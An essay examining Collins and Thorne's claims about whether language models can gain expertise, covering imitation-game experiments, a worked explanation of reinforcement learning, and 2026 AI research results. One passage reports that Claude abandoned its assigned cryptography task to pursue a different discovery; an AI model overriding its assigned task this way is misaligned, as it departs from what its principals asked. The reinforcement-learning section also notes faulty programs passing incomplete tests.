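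Collins and Thorne describe four parallel stages for language models. At first there is only speech, which models cannot access. The early writing that follows is patchy and contradictory, so they expect a model's answers to be haphazard. Once a field has nearly reached agreement, its writing is consistent, and they expect the answers to be sound. In April 2025, for instance, every model they asked said that vaccines do not cause autism.

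Errors return at the far end, where so much text repeats the same thing that a model gives the usual answer even when the question has changed. Collins and Thorne call this "overshadowing". Their example is a variation on Schrödinger's cat, a physics thought experiment in which a live cat shares a box with a radioactive substance that may trigger its death. When a blogger, Nikhil Anand, told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that the cat was dead when it went into the box and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later, the model answered 50%.

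Their evidence about early-stage questions is thinner. It consists mainly of a study of why physicists ignored a fringe paper, which did not test any models, and an experiment with a reworked version of the Monty Hall probability puzzle. Testing the prediction also requires comparing models with insiders. Physicists are often wrong about unsettled physics, so a model's errors there count against it only if insiders would have made fewer. Someone outside the field also may not be able to tell which stage a question has reached.

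The claim that models cannot access experts' talk is weaker than it was, because so much of that talk is now typed. Collins himself relied heavily on physicists' emails for two of his books about them. His reply to this point, in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016), is that the written word's "meaning rests on a raft of previous social interactions". LIGO's detectors picked up their first gravitational wave in September 2015, and he saved 104 emails from that day and the next. They came from 45 senders, of whom he roughly knew 20. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. Without knowing who a sender was, he could not tell how seriously to take the message.

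On the Tuesday, Collins told one of the physicists that he found one argument very weird. The physicist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird given who had made it. Collins did not know the person, so he did not understand the hint.

The physicist's answer ended with a winking face, so it was evidently typed. A system with access to the full archive would have had the hint, everything else that person had written, and the replies they usually got. It could learn people's reputations from these records, as a new member of the group might by reading old messages. It would miss whatever the physicists said only in corridors and over dinner. Collins thinks such conversation matters a great deal, but nobody has measured how much of it is never written down.

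Collins and Thorne do not rule out a model that learns from experts' talk. They say that neural networks, the technology behind language models, come much closer to embedding themselves in society than earlier AI did. For the expert systems of the 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down rules, which soon went out of date. A neural network finds for itself the patterns people have put into their language. The model they imagine joining a community of physicists would also learn from speech. They would even like to use models for socialisation experiments that would be unethical to run on people.

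Collins and Thorne consider it dangerous for a model to learn continually from everyone's speech. Scientific groups control who takes part in their conversations, but Collins and Thorne see no way for developers to check so much speech afterwards. This is a reason to be careful about which conversations a model learns from, but it does not show that a model could learn nothing from the right ones.

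### Expertise that fades

Membership also has to be kept up. Collins writes that his own interactional expertise faded as gravitational-wave physics changed and he saw less of the physicists. By 2015, about a decade after his busiest years among them, he was going to about one meeting a year.

Some of his technical knowledge had become dated. A test he took that year showed that he still held a belief about one source of noise that had been correct a decade earlier but no longer was. He thought a few emails or phone calls could repair gaps like that. He had also lost much of his domain-specific discrimination, his sense of which people to take seriously, because new people had joined and others had risen from obscurity. He says this sense takes years to rebuild.

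Experts whose knowledge is out of date can do harm because they keep their authority. Collins and Evans give the example of Peter Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, whose views on AIDS contributed to President Thabo Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women in South Africa. Both had been distinguished scientists, but Collins and Evans think their expertise was out of date.

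A model also loses touch with a field when its training ends, but only because the field moves on. Unlike Collins, it doesn't forget what it learned. In 2024 Collins thought it strange that ChatGPT's training had stopped in 2021, since the ability to keep up with a changing society was one of the new technology's main advantages over the old. Web search now restores some of that advantage. A model can catch up by looking up the latest papers, as Collins did with a few emails, but faster.

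But search only helps if the model uses it. Collins did not know that his belief about noise was out of date. He thought the physicists were wrong, and he found his mistake only because he was checking their answers against his own. Similarly, a model with high confidence in an outdated answer may not search, unless its developers have trained it to check anyway.

Search helps less with the loss that concerned Collins more. A model can use it to find a new paper, its citations and any published criticism, but a very recent paper has hardly any of either. Insiders would judge such a paper partly by what they know of its authors. A model can learn something from the authors' other publications, but it won't find a colleague's private opinion that one of them is careless. Access to a group's own messages would help more with this than a better search engine.

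### Why models have improved

Collins has underestimated machines before. In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, he argued that deep learning could not master human language unless the AI was embedded in society. In one example, he used Google Translate to put the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" into another language and back. It survived Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers often play cricket, but came back from French as "I plant with short leg". Baum (2020) reviewed the book in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* and thought the argument about deep learning was probably correct. Language models now handle phrases like this easily without having taken part in cricket.

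Baum doubted that an AI would need much embedding. About ten years earlier, he had asked specialists in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many subjects, whether it would need a physical robot, a virtual one, or only a text or voice connection. Most thought text or voice would probably be enough, and Baum suspected they were right. The fluency of today's models supports this view. But the survey does not settle whether membership matters, because it was about bodies, and a program that only types could still take part in a group.

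Baum also complained that the book was out of touch with current AI and that about half of its short bibliography consisted of Collins's own work. Collins more or less admits the first point. He wrote in 2024 that he was picking up bits and pieces about AI from the press and technical blogs, and that he would have no hope of passing an imitation game in the subject. By his own theory, that makes him an outsider. He defends his right to comment by saying that AI tries to reproduce human knowledge, which he has studied for decades. That qualifies him to say what a machine would have to reproduce, but is less help in judging whether or how a particular machine has done so. Thorne, his co-author in 2026, is a computer scientist, which partly makes up for this.

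In their 2026 paper, Collins and Thorne offer an explanation of why models keep getting better. When someone publishes a puzzle that models fail, people discuss it online, and later models learn from the discussion. Alternatively, a developer adds a correction by hand. Either way the next model passes, and they say the cleverness came from people. This surely happens with famous puzzles. But they also report that ChatGPT coped perfectly with a variation on the Monty Hall problem that Collins had made up, and they admit they do not know how.

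They also accept that models can improve through changes in design, scale and training. They claim only that new human writing explains "a class of apparent improvements". This is easier to defend than a claim about all improvements, but they give no general way to tell which improvements belong to the class.

Collins's 2024 paper raised a similar problem. He had reported that ChatGPT, when asked who he was, listed six books as his, but one did not exist and two were altered titles of other people's books. A referee tried a later version and did not get the same errors. Collins replied that the developers might just have added a check against a list of books, and that if there was a deeper mechanism, the referee should explain it. That is a reasonable request from someone who studies machines to understand human knowledge. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model more urgently needs to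 know whether it still makes things up, and Collins could fairly point out that a check on book titles would not stop it from doing so elsewhere.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would write new problems, keep them unpublished, and give them to two models that had learned from the same text but were trained differently afterwards. If one did much better, new human writing could not be the reason. The researchers would then have to examine what the extra training had taught it, especially whether it had learned from people's corrections or from its own attempts.

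## The view that models can learn by practice

Collins could discuss mirror suspensions with physicists but had never made one. The leading models have done some of the work they talk about, because they train by practice as well as by reading. This suggests another view, on which the distinction between talking about a field and working in it no longer applies to them, and what they could learn from language alone matters less than which kinds of work they can practise.

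### How a model practises

The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. Suppose the trainers ask the system for a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and they write some tests for it. Given 3, 9 and 5, the program should return 5. Given 7, 7 and 4, it should return 4.

The model, which has already learned to predict text, writes eight versions of the program. They differ because it chooses each word partly at random. Six versions sort the list and take the second-to-last number, which works for the first list but wrongly returns 7 for the second. The other two remove duplicates before sorting and pass both tests. The training software runs all eight versions and scores each one 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

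The software then compares each score with the average, 0.25. The two successful versions are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers in proportion to these differences, making the words of the successful versions slightly more probable and the words of the failures slightly less so. The model is then slightly more likely to deal with duplicates in similar problems. Over many tasks, a step that the model rarely took can become routine.

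If all eight versions fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Trainers therefore need tasks that the model gets right only some of the time. This kind of practice builds on what the model has already learned from predicting text, since a system that typed random characters would almost never produce a working program.

Such practice still differs from reading. Text prediction rewards a model for writing what a person wrote, even if the person was wrong, whereas a test rewards a program that works, even if nobody has ever written one like it. The model also learns from its own mistakes, which textbooks may not cover, without anyone having to explain how to fix them. Collins's laser builders likewise put their capacitors in the right place without understanding why it mattered, but they had to copy the arrangement from people who already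 used it, while a model can find a good method by trial and error.

A human apprentice gets much more than a score, including a master's remarks and a sense of what colleagues respect. People also still decide what counts as success for the model. If the trainers had forgotten to test the programs on a list with two sevens, all eight would have passed, and the training would not have discouraged the faulty ones.

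Programming is a profession, so a model that writes working software already has some contributory expertise. It is harder to show that a model can add to a research field, but several results from the autumn of 2026 provide evidence.

### Contributions from 2026

Two of the best-known problems in theoretical computer science are 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. APSP asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. After failing for decades to lower either exponent, researchers hypothesized that neither could be lowered, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted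 both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would by itself save only about 1% of the steps, so the result's importance is theoretical.

Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version of Claude to verify and improve cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session produced 16 million tokens, or word fragments, with no human input.

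The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. It modifies a method that Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Schönhage's older identity turned out to have the right structure.

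Anthropic then gave the algorithm to the two researchers, who simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. They replaced one of Claude's reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another, with reductions already in the literature. Theorists had mostly devised those to show that problems were hard, but the same reductions also extended the new speed-up to dozens of problems at once. Claude had the decisive idea, and it had such wide consequences because of the work a community of people had already done.

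The second result concerns multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The obvious method takes about *n*³ operations. Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable. In November it released another proof, with the exponent checked by computer, that no lower exponent is achievable.

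Other specialists quickly built on the October proof, and such use is better evidence of a contribution than any judge's impression of fluency. The proof showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed one by generalizing a step in OpenAI's paper that obtains three products of polynomials from one multiplication. Pass encodes the polynomials so that most terms cancel when the results are shifted and added. The cancellation leaves room for part of an extra product, so *c* multiplications yield *c* + 2 products, one of them incomplete. Repeating the trick brings the exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, also gave an explicit method.

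The third case comes from biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, the company's general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), adds that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In laboratory tests with the protein company Onava, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target.

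The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19%, though in a separate experiment. GPT-6 did better at redesigning parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 bound. So the general model did a substantial part of the design work, but the 10.9% can't be credited to GPT-6.2 alone because specialized models also contributed.

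### Collins's answer, and how to test it

These results contradict Collins and Thorne's general claim that language models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that the written record does not discuss. Nobody had written down the 3SUM algorithm. But Collins and Thorne make an exception for what Collins calls hypernormal science, an idea he had developed several years earlier.

*Hypernormal science and its significance* (Collins, Shrager and colleagues, 2023) describes how agreement builds up in a field. Researchers first agree on the basic concepts, then on how to do experiments and which apparatus works best, and they develop a shared language. Most science gets no further, and its specialists can talk to each other but can't do each other's jobs. In a hypernormal field, anyone can take on a colleague's task with little preparation. Commercial firms can then take over routine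 work, people without scientific training can do parts of it from instructions, and eventually machines can too.

Their main example is certain parts of molecular biology. Jeff Shrager, one of the co-authors, had trained in computer science and psychology. He studied biology from textbooks on his commuter train, then volunteered in a laboratory, and took about a year to learn most of the skills for an experiment that led to a publication. He worked from printed protocols and ordered custom-made DNA over the web. Critics objected that he had switched his lights on and off abruptly, when real dawn is gradual, but nobody questioned his measurements. Collins and his co-authors cannot imagine a newcomer reading a few textbooks and then contributing to gravitational-wave physics this way.

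Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines that master games with fixed rules should not contribute to hypernormal research, where progress comes from solving many set puzzles and needs time and resources more than creativity. This view predicts the protein results fairly well, because the work belongs to the discipline that supplied the main example, a company could help with the laboratory tests, and specialized programs were already designing proteins.

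It predicts the mathematical results less well. Theoretical computer scientists cannot do each other's jobs with little preparation. Maier writes that experts in algebraic complexity will have to judge the geometrical core of the November proof, and a specialist in cryptography could hardly replace them. Two leading specialists had tried an approach similar to the one in the 3SUM algorithm and failed, so finding the algorithm was not a routine puzzle that any trained person could have solved with enough time.

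Collins treats agreement about standards and interchangeable skills as stages of one process, but mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof even though their skills are not interchangeable. This suggests that hypernormality is too strict a condition. Perhaps machines can contribute wherever a field's members accept the same test of success, whoever or whatever did the work. That would cover programming, mathematics and protein binding. It would also explain why these fields suit reinforcement learning, which also needs a test of success.

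Collins could accept this change, but he would have to give up the idea that machines succeed only where creativity is unnecessary. Or he could call any problem with a checkable answer a puzzle. "Puzzle-solving" would then include much of what theorists regard as their most original work, and machines' success at it would no longer show that a field was routine.

The theory also risks being circular. Collins and Thorne write that if computers do generate contributory knowledge in some fields, those fields "must be close to being hypernormal". If a machine's success is enough to make a field hypernormal, no success can count against the theory. To make a real prediction, someone has to classify the fields before seeing how machines perform in them. The 2023 paper offers independent signs, such as how quickly newcomers become useful, whether firms can take over some of the work, and what critics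 still dispute. By those signs, parts of molecular biology are hypernormal and research in complexity theory is not, so the original theory is right about one case and wrong about the other.

The mathematical results also went against prevailing opinion. Theorists had built a large literature on the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, and many expected the matrix exponent to be 2. Collins and Thorne would expect overshadowing here, and text prediction alone may well cause it. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on what people expected, so a model that has learned to look for proofs has some protection against received opinion. That protection was probably easier to use here because theorists had presented these ideas as open hypotheses and invited others to attack them.

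The 2023 paper warns against treating success in a small domain, such as solving mathematical problems, as a sign of general intelligence. That warning still applies to the 3SUM result, which does not show that Claude could choose between two detector designs. But it is a weaker reason to dismiss the achievement, because most human scientists also contribute in only one small domain.

### Work without a quick score

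Even within one science, only some work can be checked quickly. In gravitational-wave physics, it took decades to calculate the first waveform for two black holes spiralling together. After that, physicists could produce variations routinely, and they had about 250,000 by the time of the first detection. A model could practise such calculations and check its answers. It could not practise judging whether LIGO's designers understood the noise well enough to start building, because nobody could be sure until the detector was running, and no trainer could build it a thousand times.

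Collins and Thorne put the science of Covid lockdowns even further from hypernormal science, because it depends on whether people will obey the rules and on how to weigh health against schooling and jobs. They find it very hard to see how computers could contribute. Computers would also lack a score to learn from, since each lockdown happened once and nobody can rerun it under other rules.

Practice elsewhere might still help a model with such questions. Writing programs and proofs rewards checking each step and trying another route when one fails, and these habits help with almost any problem. But practice tasks usually come with a clearly stated problem and a test already written. Someone advising on a new detector has to work out what the problem is and what would count as solving it, and a model gets little experience of either from such tasks.

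Among the 2026 results, protein design comes closest to showing that practice in programming carries over to another field. Only a laboratory test can show conclusively whether a design works, and that takes far longer than running a program against tests. For one target, a protein called IL-7Rα, GPT-6 proposed how the designed protein might fit against it, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that fit. This looks like programming skill applied to biology. But GPT-6 has presumably also read a great deal of biology, and the finished model's success rate can't separate the effects of reading and practice. A clearer test would give the model the same design tasks before and after its training on programs.

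In mathematics, a proof checker can score a proof but not its importance. Claude abandoned its assigned task for something far more important, which could reflect good judgement or be a by-product of looking for weaknesses in the constructions it had to verify. The OpenAI model that proved the 9/4 lower bound first needed another result, about how large a circuit must be to decide whether all items in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that this result settled a question open since the 1970s, and that two outside mathematicians noticed this after OpenAI had missed it. They recognized its importance because they knew what their field had been trying to prove.

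Theorists now need the same kind of knowledge to choose new assumptions from which to argue that problems are hard, because they can no longer rely on the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest several, including one about a version of their triangle-counting problem that the new algorithm does not speed up. A useful assumption has to survive years of attempts to refute it and have consequences for many other problems. A model that has practised proofs can try to refute each candidate, and any refutation it finds rules that candidate out. If it finds none, specialists still have to decide which assumption is worth building on, and any score for that decision will come years too late to train the model that advised them.

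## Experiments in which people try to pass as insiders

Collins and Evans rely on members of a field to judge whether someone talks about it as they do, since this can't be checked with proof-checking software or a laboratory test. In their imitation game, a member of a group acts as judge and questions two hidden players, another member and an outsider pretending to be one, to work out which is which. If the outsider has learned the group's talk well enough, the judge can only guess.

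The game and the Turing test both come from a parlour game in which hidden men and women pretended to be each other in written answers. Collins points out that Alan Turing originally proposed, in 1950, to call a computer intelligent if it could pretend to be a woman as well as a man could. Later tests usually compare a computer with a person. The Cardiff researchers went back to using people in every role, to study what people learn from those they spend time with.

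### How the game works

The three players sit apart and exchange typed messages. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, and reads the other two players' answers. The genuine member has to answer as themselves, without trying to sound typical. In *Groups and Individuals*, Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019) told judges to ask for reasons and explanations because one-word answers reveal little, but otherwise judges could ask almost anything. A good judge asks about something that a fellow member would know and an outsider would not, and thinking of such questions takes some inside knowledge.

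Researchers often run the game in both directions. In trials on blindness, for example, a blind judge questions a blind person and a sighted person pretending to be blind. Most sighted people spend little time with blind people, so researchers expect the judge to identify the pretender and call this the "identify" condition. In the "chance" condition, a sighted judge questions a sighted person and a blind person pretending to be sighted. Blind people have talked with sighted people all their lives, so the judge should do no better than chance. Running both conditions helps researchers rule out the possibility that pretenders pass only because judges ask dull questions, since they should then pass in both directions.

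The Cardiff team sums up a set of games with an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + undecided)

Suppose 12 of 20 judges pick the genuine member, 4 pick the pretender and 4 cannot decide. The ratio is (12 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.4. It would be 1 if every judge caught the pretender and about 0 if they were all guessing. It would also be 0 if all 20 declined to choose, so the ratio is more informative alongside the counts.

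Live games take a lot of time, so the team reuses them. They put the questions from a live game to more pretenders online, pair each new set of answers with the genuine member's original ones, and send each pair to new judges. This produces many judgements in less time, but many of them depend on the same few questions and genuine answers.

The results also depend on how well the judges and genuine members play. In 84 games about gender, men pretended to be women or women pretended to be men. Teams played 36 games and individuals played 48. Evans and colleagues report that pretenders of both sexes did worse when teams wrote the questions and the genuine answers. They had expected this because a team can discard weak questions and has to agree on answers that reflect shared experience. Pretenders needed just as much knowledge of the other sex when they faced individuals, but they were less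 likely to be found out if they lacked it.

Pass rates also depend on how varied the imitated group is. If its members lead varied lives, many different answers will sound plausible, but someone imitating a very uniform group has to say almost exactly the right thing. A high pass rate among men pretending to be women therefore does not show that men understand women better than sociologists understand physicists.

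In the late 1980s, Collins tried and failed to show that women were better than men at spotting men who were pretending to be women. He and Evans later blamed a small difference and a crude design, and say that in an improved version, both male and female judges catch pretenders more often than chance. The European Research Council funded a much larger programme from 2011 to 2016. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), a main early aim was to find out how many games it takes to get a ratio that changes little when researchers repeat the study in the same place. The best-known trials came before that programme and were much smaller, so they are better evidence of which pretenders do well than of their success rates.

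### Colour, pitch and blindness

Collins and Evans began testing for interactional expertise in 2004, in trials on colour blindness and perfect pitch (the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison). They published the trials in 2006, with Rodrigo Ribeiro and Martin Hall, as *Experiments with Interactional Expertise*.

Colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk about red traffic lights and green grass. When they pretended to have normal colour vision, judges could not tell them from people who had it. In an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), Collins attributes this to their lifelong immersion in the language of people who see colour. The four researchers used perfect pitch as a contrast, because most people rarely talk with anyone who has it about what it is like, and so should be easy to catch if they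 claim to have it. They concluded that judges could identify pretenders who lacked immersion in a group's talk, but not those who had plenty of it.

Colour blindness is a fairly easy test, because most colour-blind people see some colours and confuse only certain ones, so they could be drawing partly on their own experience. In 2007 Collins and Evans used a harder test, with people who had been blind since early childhood and could not draw on experience of seeing. Blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind.

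Sighted people were worse at passing as blind than blind people were at passing as sighted. If first-hand experience mattered most, the sighted people should have done better, because they can get some idea of blindness by closing their eyes or walking through a dark house, while someone blind from birth has no way to try out sight. The result suggests that sighted people's lack of conversation with blind people mattered more than the experience they could get.

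*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) points out a weakness in the analysis. Collins and Evans treated every result as independent, although some participants played more than one role over several rounds. Someone who had just answered questions as a genuine member could use what they learned when they became the judge. Arsal and colleagues did not think this mattered much for a study of how knowledge spreads socially, but it makes the result look more precise than it was.

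### Collins among the physicists

Collins was the only pretender in the first physics test. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a different gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. A go-between passed on all the emails so that nobody could see who had written what. The organisers then sent the questions and both sets of answers to nine other gravitational-wave physicists, who knew that Collins had written one of the sets.

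Seven of the nine judges said they could not tell Collins from the real physicist. The other two chose Collins as the real physicist. *Nature* reported the result in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion of a hoax because he thinks he passed by understanding the physics.

The questioner in the test could not ask for mathematics and did not ask personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's PhD. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style and told the judges to concentrate on the substance. Collins and Evans acknowledge these restrictions. They say that experiments are messy, and that this is one reason nobody should have to pass an imitation game before claiming interactional expertise.

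Most of these rules are easy to defend. Knowing a supervisor's name shows that someone was a student, but not that they understand noise in a detector. The ban on mathematics is harder to justify. Physics World's reviewer objected that a single mathematical problem would surely have exposed Collins. Collins and Evans point out that committees leave the calculations to be done elsewhere, which is a good reason to ban mathematics from a test of committee talk. But the strong interactional hypothesis covers any test that uses language alone, and a physicist can explain in words why one term in an equation is small enough to ignore. The test left out questions like that, which were among those Collins was most likely to fail.

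### What nine judges can prove

None of the nine judges correctly identified the physicist, but this result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with more than a quarter of all gravitational-wave physicists being able to do so. If a proportion *p* of them would have got it right, the chance that nine judges picked at random would all fail is (1 − *p*)⁹. That chance is 39% if *p* is 10% and 13% if *p* is 20%, and it does not fall to 5% until *p* reaches about 28%.

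These judges could say that they could not tell, and most did, so a 28% rate of correct identification should not be compared with the 50% expected from guessing in a forced choice. If 28% of physicists picked the right person, hardly any picked the wrong one and the rest stayed undecided, physicists would have some real ability to tell the two apart. Only two of the nine judges made a choice. Both were wrong, which would happen a quarter of the time if they were guessing. The identification ratio was (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or −0.22, but with so few choices the minus sign means little.

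All nine judges also read the same seven pairs of answers. More judges would have shown more precisely how physicists react to those answers, but not how Collins would have handled other questions. The result also depends on the one physicist he was compared with. Collins would have looked better beside a specialist who wrote hurried or vague answers, and worse beside one who explained things well. The researchers would have needed more sets of questions and more physicists to find out how reliably he could pass, even if only a few judges read each set.

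Larger samples can also give imprecise results. In *Who are you?* (2026), people tried to pass as a particular individual rather than a member of a group. Interrogators identified the right person in 17 of 30 games, or 57%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 73%, so the interrogators might have had no skill or been able to get nearly three games in four right. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists unless the test was big enough to find one.

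In the first physics test, nine specialists who knew that one of the players was a sociologist read seven of his technical answers and found nothing that gave him away. Few outsiders could do that, but it is far from enough to show that he matched a physicist across the field.

Most imitation games also compare groups rather than test one person, and Collins and Evans stress that a group's pass rate does not show which of its members have the expertise. They suggest that researchers who can't take a real test ask themselves which kinds of question they would fail, and whether those gaps matter for what they want to claim. Wehrens and Hipple Walters used the game similarly in *Understanding Each Other In The Medical Encounter*, to see which parts of each other's experience therapists and patients could describe and where they had difficulty. For someone deciding whether to take advice, a list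 of such gaps would often be more useful than an overall pass or fail.

### The second physics test

In 2015 Collins took a more elaborate test to find out how much his expertise had faded. Sathyaprakash, a physics professor at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions. One was about how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if the laser were ten times more powerful. Another was about what it would mean if the detectors ran for five years and found nothing, despite a supernova in our galaxy and 200 short gamma-ray bursts during that time.

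Nine people answered the questions: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work on the subject. The markers were four other gravitational-wave physicists, two social scientists familiar with Collins's work, two who were not, and Collins himself, who marked everything four months after writing his own answers. They received the 72 answers in random order and gave each one from 1 point ("does not know GW physics") to 4 points ("knows GW physics"), so a full set of eight answers could score between 8 and 32.

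| Who answered | Marked by physicists in the field | Marked by informed social scientists | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists in the field | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Other physicists and astronomers | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The four specialists who marked the answers rated Collins two points below their colleagues and six above the astronomers. This is better evidence than the first test. Judges who can't tell Collins from a physicist may simply be poor judges, but the eight-point gap between specialists and astronomers shows that these markers could tell good answers from bad.

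The astronomers' low score is the more surprising result. They averaged 2.4 points an answer, where 2 meant "unconvincing", and the informed social scientists averaged 2.1. The highest-scoring astronomer told Collins that their knowledge came from seminars, semi-popular articles, and papers they had read while serving on peer review and policy committees. So a scientist who had helped judge such research could not talk about it much better than a well-briefed sociologist. Collins concludes that there are no general-purpose "science experts in white coats".

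Three astronomers in one department cannot represent all astronomers, and Collins was the organiser, a player and a marker. His score comes from one set of eight answers, so with other questions the two-point gap between him and the physicists could easily have vanished or doubled.

His total score also didn't show that his belief about noise was outdated. The second question was which kinds of noise the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, would reduce by being underground and having very cold equipment. Collins thought the main reason for going underground was to reduce noise from gravity gradients, which are small changes in the gravitational pull on the mirrors as nearby matter moves. He was thinking of wind, which changes the density of the air above the detector, and a shallow tunnel is enough to avoid that effect. But over the previous decade, physicists had found that the effect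 of the air was small. The serious problem was the tiny ripples that seismic noise makes in the ground, which only a much deeper tunnel would avoid. Physicists also had other ways to compensate for the ripples, so few of them were considering a tunnel that deep.

Collins's answer had a basis in published work. A review article from 2000 attributed gravity gradients to tides and weather, and one from 2011 attributed them to seismic waves. Someone who knew only that he had scored 25 against the specialists' 27 would have had no reason to doubt what he said about tunnels.

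### Crossing a street

Arsal and colleagues ran the largest of these trials that measured judges' skill separately from their bias. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine walking up to a junction with traffic lights and crossing the road, saying aloud what they would notice and decide. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth and the eighth since age three. Everyone did the task once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group, which produced 32 accounts.

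The genuine accounts include details that outsiders might not think of. One blind person said they wait for the cars in the nearest lane to start straight ahead, because those cars shield them from others turning left across their path. They also exaggerate their first movement off the kerb, waving a hand forward, so that drivers turning right will notice. A sighted person pretending to be blind said they would listen to the traffic, feel for the button and follow the markings with a cane. These are sensible steps, and someone might think of most of them by closing their eyes and considering the problem.

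The 221 judges read or listened to the accounts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine or pretended. They could not ask questions. Of the judges, 46 were blind and 136 were sighted people, mostly students, who had little contact with blind people. The other 39 were sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around. They had master's degrees in the subject and an average of 13 years' experience.

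Counting correct answers is a poor way to compare such judges, because some people are readier than others to believe what they read. A judge who calls everything genuine gets every genuine account right without having any skill. Arsal and colleagues therefore used a measure called sensitivity, or *d*′. In its simplest form it is

*d*′ = *z*(share of genuine accounts called genuine) − *z*(share of pretended accounts called genuine)

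where *z* converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve. A judge who calls 68% of the genuine accounts genuine, and 32% of the pretended ones, has a *d*′ of about 0.94. A judge who calls 90% of both genuine has a *d*′ of 0. The study estimated *d*′ with a statistical model that also allowed for differences between judges and between accounts. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

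| Judges | Blind people against sighted pretenders | Sighted people against blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.26) | 0.24 (−0.08 to 0.57) |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 (0.35 to 1.01) | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.73) |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 (0.15 to 0.73) | 0.67 (0.37 to 0.96) |

As expected, blind judges were good at catching sighted people who pretended to be blind. But sighted judges also caught blind people pretending to be sighted more often than chance, which contradicts the prediction that blind people can pass. Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been right that people cannot fully understand an activity they cannot do.

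The conflict with Collins and Evans is smaller than that suggests. In both studies, insiders found blind pretenders harder to detect than sighted ones. In the street-crossing study, sighted judges had a *d*′ of 0.67 against blind pretenders, while blind judges had 0.94 against sighted pretenders. An unbiased judge with those scores would be right about 63% and 68% of the time, which is not a large difference. But the results do contradict the stronger claim that blind people's accounts are indistinguishable from sighted people's.

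The judges may have relied partly on cues unrelated to sight. The blind people's genuine accounts averaged 338 words, against 184 for the sighted people pretending to be blind, so a judge could have beaten chance in that condition just by believing the longer accounts. Length cannot explain how sighted judges identified blind people pretending to be sighted, because those accounts averaged 77 words and the genuine sighted ones 85, which was not a statistically significant difference. Age might partly explain it, since the blind speakers averaged 47 years old and the sighted speakers 27, while the sighted judges were mostly around 21. These judges may have recognised people who talked more like themselves.

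The format could also have hurt the blind pretenders. They had one attempt at an open-ended description and nobody to respond to, while interactional expertise is supposed to appear in conversation. But a judge who could ask follow-up questions might have caught even more of them. Finding out which effect is larger would require a version with live questioning and speakers of similar ages.

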